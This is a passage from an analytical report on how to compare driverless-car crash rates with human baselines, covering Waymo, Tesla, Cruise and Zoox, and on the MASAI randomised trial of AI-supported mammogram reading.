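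The correction for unreported minor crashes is very uncertain. A study that recorded volunteers' driving with cameras and sensors estimated that 84% of reportable property-damage crashes never reach the police, which implies a multiplier of 6.25 instead of 2.5. For San Francisco, the multiplier of 2.5 gives 10.5 crashed vehicles per million miles, and 6.25 gives 17.6. University of Michigan researchers who tracked mostly ride-hailing drivers in the city found 64.9, with no clear lower limit on what counted as a crash. A fleet with 20 minor crashes per million miles would have nearly twice as many as humans if the human rate is 10.5, but 69% fewer if it is 64.9.

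More serious crashes are easier to compare. NHTSA estimates that police reports miss 6% of seriously injured people. But in San Francisco, 39% of vehicle occupants and 28% of pedestrians with severe injuries in hospital records had no police report. Waymo doesn't correct its serious-injury baseline for missing reports, which probably makes its cars look worse relative to human drivers than they are. Analysts assume that every fatal crash is recorded.

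California's database is also missing some crashes without injuries, because police agencies there don't have to submit reports of them. Only a third of San Francisco's recorded crashes involve property damage alone, compared with 71% nationally. The missing reports could help explain why the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than humans in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* also suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the difference.

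Researchers can remove minor crashes from the fleet's record instead of adding missing human crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried several ways of doing this with 828 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Of these, 243 involved a visible injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. The number fell to 119 when Jang counted a tow only if the other vehicle was towed. Jang also had a language model read the reports and judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It kept 230, or 295 with the doubtful cases.

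Tows are misleading because companies collect cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. Across Jang's full set of reports, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Reading the reports also has a weakness, because the operators write them. In 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the description never mentioned the airbag and the model judged the crash not reportable.

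### Which humans belong in the baseline

The usual baseline includes every driver in the area, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo uses it to estimate its effect on the "status quo", meaning how many crashes would happen if local drivers covered the same miles. This baseline is the natural measure for public health and the only one with good public data at every level of severity. But it assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces an average human mile.

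A stricter baseline leaves out bad driving. Goodall's "model driver", which Scanlon and colleagues describe in *Building Scientific Consensus*, is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Suppose drivers spend a share p of their miles in a risky state that multiplies their crash rate by R. If their overall rate is r, their rate when driving well is

r₀ = r / (1 − p + pR)

If drivers were drunk for 2% of their miles (p) and ten times as likely to crash then (R), the model driver's crash rate would be 15% below the average. Comparing a machine with this baseline shows whether it matches people at their best, but p and R are hard to measure, especially for fatal crashes. Goodall took his estimates from studies that follow ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors. The largest American study covers about 34 million miles, and on average drivers would be in only about 0.6 fatal crashes over that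 distance.

A rough calculation shows how much a stricter baseline could matter. Removing the 30% of American road deaths that involve alcohol-impaired driving, but keeping all the miles, lowers the 2024 rate from 1.19 to 0.83 per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need 360 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier, instead of 252 million. (Removing the drunk drivers' miles as well would bring the figure down a little.)

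Waymo also compares its software with a simulated driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argued for a similar standard, the "nominal safe driver", because an ordinary driving test covers only basic skills, not emergencies. The simulated driver can show whether an attentive person would have avoided a particular collision, but it cannot provide a crash rate, because people are attentive only some of the time and nobody logs their attentive miles separately.

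Drivers of recent cars are a better comparison for driverless fleets than drivers of all cars, because the fleets will compete with newer vehicles that have features such as automatic braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than these newer cars, and 88% and 92% fewer than all cars. The newer cars therefore had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average. People who buy new cars may also be safer drivers, so the cars themselves may account for only part of this difference. Claims are also a poor record of deaths, and they leave out crashes for which nobody seeks compensation from the driver.

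For a taxi service, an obvious comparison is with other taxis. dshr (2026), a technology blogger, criticises reports that compare Tesla's robotaxis with "normal drivers" instead. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with Uber and other ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often than those drivers over about a million driverless miles, while the cars of Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, crashed considerably more often over about 750,000. But the study counted crashes of any severity, and human drivers probably reported a smaller share of their minor crashes than the companies did. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and miles for professional drivers across the range of outcomes. The Michigan ride-hailing study covered 5.6 million miles, far too few to measure a death rate.

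Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the test for careless driving, which is whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would. A court can apply that test to a single incident, but turning the standard into a crash rate is much harder, because someone would have to decide which drivers qualify and then find out how far they drive. Deaths per mile for all British drivers cannot show whether a fleet meets the standard, because that figure includes careless drivers.

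### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla publishes crash rates for FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a human watches and takes over when necessary. These rates describe the human and the software together, so even a perfectly matched comparison would not show how often the software would crash without a human supervising.

Tesla compares the system with an estimated average for American drivers and with its own cars driven manually. On its methodology page, Tesla acknowledges that unreported crashes, sampling and differences between fleets could raise or lower the estimated American average. It calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct, and the safety improvement "clear and undeniable".

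Tesla's comparison with American drivers has several mismatches. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many modern safety features. The office also objected that Tesla's human figure includes less severe crashes, although federal data on airbag deployments would be a closer match. The mismatch in severity can be large. In the national figures from Scanlon and colleagues, tow-away crashes are 1.8 times as common as airbag crashes, and police-reported crashes are 4.2 times as common.

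Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active at impact or in the five seconds before. NHTSA's reporting order uses a 30-second window. If a driver takes over in an emergency and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla's rule leaves the crash out of the FSD count, which lowers FSD's crash rate. If the crash then goes into the manual count, it also raises the manual crash rate that FSD is compared with.

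Comparing Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) with manually driven Teslas largely removes the difference in vehicle age, but the two groups may still drive on different roads. Drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and they may do so mostly on easy roads. Tesla separates highway from non-highway driving, but in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman finds its definition of a highway unclear. Interstates are among the safest American roads and state highways are among the most dangerous, and their death rates may differ by a factor of five. If FSD miles are mostly on interstates and manual miles are mostly on rural state routes, FSD will look safer even if it has no effect on safety.

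Koopman also notes that Tesla's baseline has about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, while NHTSA's death rate is 1.9 times as high in rural areas as in urban ones. He treats this as a 5.7-fold discrepancy, which overstates the conflict because the first figure compares collisions by road type and the second compares deaths by location. Still, the difference between the figures shows why one can infer little about deaths from a reduction in collisions on Tesla's "highways".

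Tesla's European figures, which support its application for EU-wide approval, have the same problem. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that cars using the system had 4.1 times fewer crashes over 63 million miles than manually driven Teslas with their active safety features on. The two groups of cars are similar, but drivers still chose when to use the system.

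Tesla's dashboard *Article 39* reports 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries without a collision "due to" the system's performance. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 3.8 such collisions per million miles, slightly above the US rate of 3.3 vehicles involved in police-reported crashes of every kind per million miles. The count also excludes collisions that Tesla does not attribute to its system, whereas ordinary human baselines include crashes regardless of fault.

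The criticism of Tesla's robotaxis depends just as heavily on the baseline. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 paid miles in Austin, all with a safety monitor in the car. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) put this at four times the human rate, based on Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. The ratio was almost nine when the human baseline included only police-reported crashes, and 3.5 when it also allowed for unreported ones.

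None of these baselines clearly matches what robotaxi operators have to report. Scanlon and colleagues give two national estimates for crashes with any damage or injury, which work out to about 7 or 16 crashes over 800,000 miles. Tesla's 14 could therefore be twice the human number or slightly below it. Tesla's record gives no reason to think that the robotaxis were safer than humans, but "four times worse" is much more precise than the evidence allows. The record is also weak evidence about cars without a monitor, because the monitors may have prevented other crashes.

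### Choosing the outcome after seeing the data

Suppose a company's fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers. The company compares it with them in five cities on four outcomes, which makes 20 comparisons. Each has up to a 2.5% chance of showing a significant reduction by luck. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

Splitting each comparison by 11 crash types would give 220 tests and, on average, between five and six false reductions. A company that published only those could report several safety benefits that do not exist. The true chances are somewhat different because the outcomes overlap. For example, one serious crash may also count as an injury crash and an airbag crash. Trying several baselines or date ranges for each test creates more opportunities for a false reduction.

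With rare events, selective reporting can also exaggerate a real benefit. In the earlier example of 300 million miles, the result was statistically significant only if there were no deaths. If a fleet has half the human death rate and its company publishes only significant results, any reduction it publishes will be 100%, twice the true one.

Researchers can also distort a comparison by leaving out an outcome. Scanlon and colleagues criticise a study by Cummings that removed fatal crashes from the count but kept the miles driven on those trips, which in effect counted the trips as safe.

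In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Scanlon and colleagues warn that the temptation to pick favourable comparisons grows as fleets drive further, because more subgroups become large enough to test. They want companies and regulators to publish their baselines while mileage is still low, in a plan that states the outcomes, data sources and adjustments, and estimates when there will be enough miles for a significant result. The plan should also fix the period to analyse, since results can differ between a company's whole history, its latest software and its most recent miles. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues published human crash rates on freeways for use as baselines in later comparisons.

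The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, written by academics, insurers, developers and independent researchers, turns this advice into requirements. Studies must use the same crash definitions for humans and machines and match the roads and conditions in which they drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites these requirements and argues that more data help only if they reduce doubt about how the observations bear on the claim. For example, extra miles would not correct a study that compares automated taxis downtown with human drivers in rural areas.

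The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Equal increases in miles per crash can look like equal improvements even when they reduce crashes by different amounts. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 50%, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by 25%.

The International Organization for Standardization is developing a technical specification on the same subject, ISO/NP TS 25536, which was still at a preliminary stage in December 2025. A standard could make it easier to spot a company that changes its outcome or baseline after seeing the results, but it would not help much without mileage data. As the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless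 mileage voluntarily. For other fleets, outside researchers cannot calculate a reliable crash rate to compare with any human baseline.

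## What driverless fleets have shown so far

Most evidence on the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo's fleet, because mileage from other operators is unavailable. Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers, released on September 24 (Waymo, 2026), covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

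The headline figures are percentages, but Waymo also gives the number of crashes avoided, which is enough to work out the counts behind them. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 94.82%, or 55 fewer crashes. If human drivers would have had B crashes over the same distance and Waymo had x, then

B − x = 55 and x / B = 0.0518

so B is about 58 and x is 3. The table gives the same calculation for the other two main outcomes, with exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known.

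| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human drivers would have had | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The bottom row is strong evidence even though it rests on three crashes. A count of 3 is consistent with a true average between 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives a rate ratio between 0.011 and 0.15. Drivers at the human rate would have essentially no chance of so few serious crashes. The reduction is clearly large, but the 95% figure is less certain, since one crash more or fewer would have made it 93% or 97%.

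The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none.

### Serious crashes that may be missing

Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report grades someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal. If Waymo cannot get the report before publication, it marks the case "unknown". The rule is reasonable because the human baseline uses the same police grades, but it can leave out crashes that were in fact serious.

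It seems to have left out at least one serious crash in Phoenix, where the published rates imply only one but two appear to qualify. The first is the motorcycle crash in Tempe in September 2025, for which Waymo's federal report lists a death. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of the second, in Scottsdale in June 2026. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo stopped at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The police may have graded those injuries as less severe, or their report may not have arrived in time to be counted.

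Teoh and colleagues also found two driverless Waymo crashes with serious injuries by the end of 2024. With these and the fatal San Francisco crash of January 2025, Waymo has reported at least five serious or fatal crashes. If the count were five instead of three, the reduction would be 91%, with an interval from 80% to 97%. The difference from human drivers would remain statistically significant with as many as 40 serious crashes.

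Reports from after June show the same difference between alleged and police-graded injuries. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a July crash in Los Angeles in which a car seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. The Machine Record also lists a September crash in the same city, in which an SUV drove the wrong way through an intersection into a Waymo, and an October crash in Atlanta, in which a speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped for it, and two of the car's passengers reported serious injuries. At more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet drove around 70 million miles in those four months, over which human drivers would have had about 15 such crashes. The fleet had three, which may still look like a sharp rise from its earlier three in 271 million miles.

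### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested Waymo's record in a different way. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Operators often file several records for one crash, and removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped about a quarter because they happened off public roads, because a human was driving, or because they weren't crashes, as when a parking-gate arm came down on a car. They also set aside two with missing narratives, which left 736.

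All three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. Two of them had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both as reportable. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas. The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

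That interval covers only chance, and how the researchers coded the incidents matters more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the sample, which the researchers coded as 25 "yes", 39 "maybe" and 308 "no". Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human one if only the 25 were counted, and 83% higher if all 372 were. So the result depends on the judgement that most of these reports describe contacts that human drivers would never have mentioned to the police.

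Good evidence supports that judgement. Waymo estimates that no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues also checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. When Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the same kind of sample, it judged 26.8% of incidents reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. The same increase in Waymo's count would raise the rate ratio only to about 0.4. Waymo's rate would match that of human drivers only if Teoh and colleagues had wrongly dismissed 139 of its 308 "no" cases.

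The results by city vary a good deal. The intervals in the table again treat the human rate as known.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Human drivers would have had | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.34) |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.63) |
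| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | 1.04 (0.13 to 3.7) |

Austin is the only city where Waymo did no better than human drivers, but that result is based on two crashes. Waymo's crash rate would have been 48% below the human rate with one crash and 55% above it with three. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and had about 5 airbag crashes, while human drivers would have had 49 over the same distance.

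Waymo's vehicles have fewer injury crashes than human drivers under any reasonable baseline, but the size of the reduction depends considerably on which baseline is used. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, two and a half times the IIHS figure of 1.49, mainly because Waymo gives more weight to dense districts and corrects for unreported crashes. The rate for Waymo's own vehicles, 0.67 per million miles, is 82% below Waymo's human baseline. In a deliberately harsh comparison with the lower IIHS baseline, it is still 55% below.

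### What the record can show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues give Waymo a rate ratio of 0.00 for fatal crashes, because its cars had none in the study period. Among human-driven vehicles, 4,895 were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 1.1 would be expected over Waymo's 50 million miles, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes. By the rule of three, the true ratio could be as high as 2.7 at 95% confidence.

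The study period ended on December 31, 2024, nineteen days before the fatal San Francisco crash, in which the Waymo was standing still. If the study had included January, Waymo's total would have been about 57 million miles, and that one crash would have raised its rate ratio for fatal crashes from 0 to 0.8, close to parity with human drivers.

At least three fatal crashes have involved Waymo's cars. In the second, a motorcycle in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, according to the company's federal report on Platform Aeronaut. The third is the Dallas crash of August 2026. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, mentions a fatal collision but gives no details. That collision may be the Dallas crash or a fourth.

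Only the first two happened in the cities and period that Waymo's comparison covers. At the IIHS human rate, drivers would be expected to have 6.0 vehicles in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, so Waymo's two give a rate ratio of 0.33 (95% interval 0.04 to 1.2). Drivers at that rate would have a 6% chance of two or fewer, which rises to 16% with the lower national baseline of 1.69 per 100 million miles. The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that Waymo has fewer deaths than human drivers would.

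Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. It instead cites simulations of past fatal crashes and the fact that its cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk or distracted.

The fleet may be close to a significant result. With two fatal crashes and the IIHS baseline, it would need about 286 million miles, less than four weeks' driving beyond the June total. A third fatal crash would raise the requirement to 352 million. Anyone who announced success at 286 million miles would have to explain why they chose that baseline and that date.

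Evidence about serious injuries can't simply replace evidence about deaths. Of the five crashes that Waymo reported as serious or fatal through June 2026, two were fatal, compared with roughly one in ten for human drivers. Five crashes are too few to show that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly, but they don't support the idea that deaths have fallen by 95% along with serious injuries.

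### Which crashes the cars avoid

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers the first 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% below the human benchmark (interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of airbag crashes was 91% below it (interval 76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase, although the study would have had little power to detect one for the rarer types.

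By June 2026 the fleet had driven nearly five times as far, and the reduction in injury crashes at intersections was still 96%, with 15 crashes compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. This is better evidence than a single analysis of the whole record would be, because Waymo published its method and first result before the fleet drove most of those miles.

Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles and 46 in the next 200 million. Unless the company changed how it counts them, the rate fell by about half, so an average over all miles and software versions understates how well the cars have done recently.

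Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of 183, are front-to-rear collisions, which have fallen by only 48%. Usually the other car hits the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Consistent with this, Waymo's own airbags deployed in only about 13 crashes, where human drivers would have had 286. These counts exclude Atlanta, for which Waymo gives no figure.

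In the airbag data, the improvement over human drivers is smallest for head-on collisions, with 9 crashes compared with 13. That difference could easily be due to chance. The small improvement matters for deaths because a careful driver can do little about a car that crosses the centre line at speed.

Jang compared the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles with the mix in a national sample of human crashes. This comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include every operator. Two differences held however Jang chose which crashes to include. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share.

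These ratios don't measure how often the cars crash. A fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix of crashes. The coding of turns is also somewhat uncertain, because the federal data have no field Jang could check it against. But coding errors could explain away the result only if the language model had missed more than half of the crashes that involved turns.

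Jang also compared how often driverless cars hit the vehicle in front with how often the vehicle behind hit them. For human drivers the two are equal, since every rear-end collision between two cars has one striking car and one struck car. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23, so they hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues' figures for Waymo are similar, at 2 as the striking car and 13 as the struck car.

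Driverless cars could also get a low ratio by braking abruptly and causing people to run into them, which wouldn't make anyone safer. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes one such case, in which a Waymo in Phoenix braked for a cat and several cars then ran into the Waymo and each other. But if this were common, Waymo's cars would be rear-ended more often than human drivers are. Teoh and colleagues found that they were rear-ended 40% less often per mile, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more.

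### Empty cars

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, for example to a pickup or a charging station, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt. Of the 64 reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo had passengers. The same collision is less likely to count as an injury crash if one of the cars is empty, so an injury comparison favours the robotaxi even if it drives no better.

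Jang estimated the size of this effect from 167 of the more severe driverless crashes.

| Crashes | Share with an injury |
|---|---|
| Driverless, empty | 14% |
| Driverless, with passengers | 44% |
| Driverless, all | 28% |
| Human drivers | 66% |

The apparent gap in severity between human drivers and all driverless cars is 37.5 percentage points. It shrinks to 21.8 points when the comparison includes only driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The adjustment is imperfect because trips with passengers may differ from empty trips in route, speed and time.

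If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those with passengers aboard, it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72% fewer than the 1,024 for human drivers. Airbag crashes are a useful check because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo also had 82% fewer of those crashes than human drivers.

A comparison of how well the software drives should adjust for empty cars or use airbag crashes, but a comparison of how many people get hurt can reasonably leave the effect in, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Empty trips also add traffic, though. With a rate ratio of 0.18, Waymo reduces injury crashes only if every 100 miles it drives replace more than 18 miles of human driving. That condition is probably easy to meet, though nobody has measured how much human driving the fleet replaces.

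### Whose data these are

The most obvious objection to this evidence is that Waymo produced most of it. The company's employees wrote the peer-reviewed paper and run the public comparison. They respond that anyone can download the crash list and the mileage and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study's coding and baseline are independent of Waymo, but its crash narratives and mileage come from the company.

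Outsiders cannot check Waymo's mileage, but an error would have to be very large to erase its cars' advantage over human drivers. Their 64 reportable crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

Missing crash reports are a more realistic worry. The federal regulator can punish operators that don't report crashes, but Cruise still failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The regulator announced a settlement with the company in 2024. Hiding a death would be much harder. Teoh and colleagues assumed that no fatal crashes went unreported, because the press would have noticed.

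The wording of the reports can also mislead. In 26 crashes, the federal data on which parts of the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car had hit the other one. Jang's language model, which classified the crashes from the operators' narratives, gave the same result in only 7. Its instructions were to ignore fault and consider only the geometry, but its answers still followed the operators' account. The narratives may mislead human readers in the same way, so claims that Waymo is rarely to blame deserve more caution than the crash counts do.

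Insurance claims offer a partial check because people other than Waymo file them. In a study of 3.8 million miles by Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. In Swiss Re's later study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims. The lack of injury claims in the first study was partly due to its small size, but the large reduction was real. Waymo employees helped write the studies, so the question of independence remains open.

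Differences in the streets driven also complicate the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where human drivers had at least 20% of theirs, even with freeways excluded. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Waymo's weighting by location partly addresses the problem by comparing its cars with people driving in the same districts, though not necessarily on the same streets. Slow streets probably affect the severity of crashes more than the total crash rate, so this problem matters most when comparing deaths.

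Critics also point out that cities with many Waymos have not become noticeably safer. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. (It calls the first change a 2.6% rise, but the counts give 0.4%.) These numbers cannot be used to test Waymo's claims, because the fleet is too small. It drove about 66 million miles in the Bay Area in the 18 months after 2024, or 44 million a year, while human drivers cover roughly 860 million a year on San Francisco's surface streets. Even if every Waymo mile replaced a human one and prevented 90% of injuries, the city would have about 130 fewer injuries and one fewer death a year. Two annual counts of around 2,900 can easily differ by 150 by chance. City totals are fair evidence against the claim that robotaxis have already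 made the streets safe, but they are almost no evidence of how well the cars drive.

### Companies that do not publish their mileage

There is much less evidence for every other operator. The IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars, 10 involving cars from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, and 10 involving other companies' cars.

Even without a company's mileage, we can calculate how far its fleet would have to have driven to match human drivers' record. Zoox's ten crashes, nearly all with a driver in the car, would match the IIHS human average if its fleet had driven 2.5 million miles. To be significantly better, it would need about 4.5 million. Zoox could make that claim testable by publishing its mileage.

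Some mileage data is available for Cruise because California's regulators collected it. Cruise had 32 reportable driverless crashes in San Francisco, as many as human drivers in the area would have in 13 million miles. The filings used in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* showed only about 750,000 miles. They may not cover all of Cruise's driving, so this comparison does not give a reliable crash rate. But it leaves out minor contacts, unlike the study's, and still supports the study's finding that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers.

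When Jang left out the largest operator, the remaining companies' cars still hit the vehicle in front far less often than they were hit from behind (ratio 0.14, interval 0.00 to 0.45). These cars also seem to be good at avoiding the vehicle ahead, but they could still have more crashes per mile than human drivers, or more fatal crashes.

Researchers using federal crash data can mistake Waymo's record for that of the whole driverless industry, because companies report the type of driver in a driverless car differently. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that selecting crashes marked "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

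## What randomised trials of clinical AI can show about serious misses

Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers means adjusting for streets, time of day, unreported crashes and empty cars, and critics can question every adjustment. A randomised trial avoids most of these adjustments. If chance decides whether a woman's mammogram gets AI-supported or ordinary reading, the two groups attend the same clinics over the same period, and doctors apply the same definition of a missed cancer to both. Chance also tends to even out unmeasured differences, such as family history. Any remaining imbalance is random, and the confidence interval allows for it. The equivalent for robotaxis would be an app that randomly assigned each ride to a driverless car or a human driver.

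Randomisation does not produce more failures, though, and it leaves less human data for comparison. Waymo can compare its cars with billions of miles of human driving, but in a trial with two equal arms, human failures are about as scarce as the machine's, and both counts add to the random error.

### The MASAI trial

The main randomised evidence on missed cancers comes from Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's primary result, the rate of interval cancers among 105,934 women who entered between April 2021 and December 2022.

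In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. In the other arm, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, which the planners expected to be about a tenth of the total. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, radiologists would by default recall women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false alarms.

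MASAI compares two ways of organising radiologists' work. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in both arms, so the trial cannot show how many cancers the software would miss on its own.

The results came out in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, gives figures of 6.4 and 5.0 for the full trial and reports that the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. The results for interval cancers came later because the researchers had to wait up to two years for those cancers to appear.

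| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (roughly, over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Why the result is non-inferior but not superior

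With about 53,000 women in each arm, the rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The rate ratio is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Under the registered plan, the trial was a success if the interval-cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with AI. The upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20 but above 1, so the trial showed non-inferiority but not superiority. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 41% of the time.

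The ASCO Post gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. For a million women screened, that means anything from 700 fewer interval cancers to 280 more.

The trial also met its target only narrowly. The standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is about √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.15, which reproduces the published confidence interval. By the same calculation, 84 interval cancers in the AI arm instead of 82 would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20, and the trial would have missed its target.

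The trial's best single estimate is a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but it did not establish that there was any reduction. Gommers and colleagues wrote that the study "was not powered to show superiority", as Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), was less careful, describing a "clinically relevant improvement" with a 12% reduction in interval cancers.

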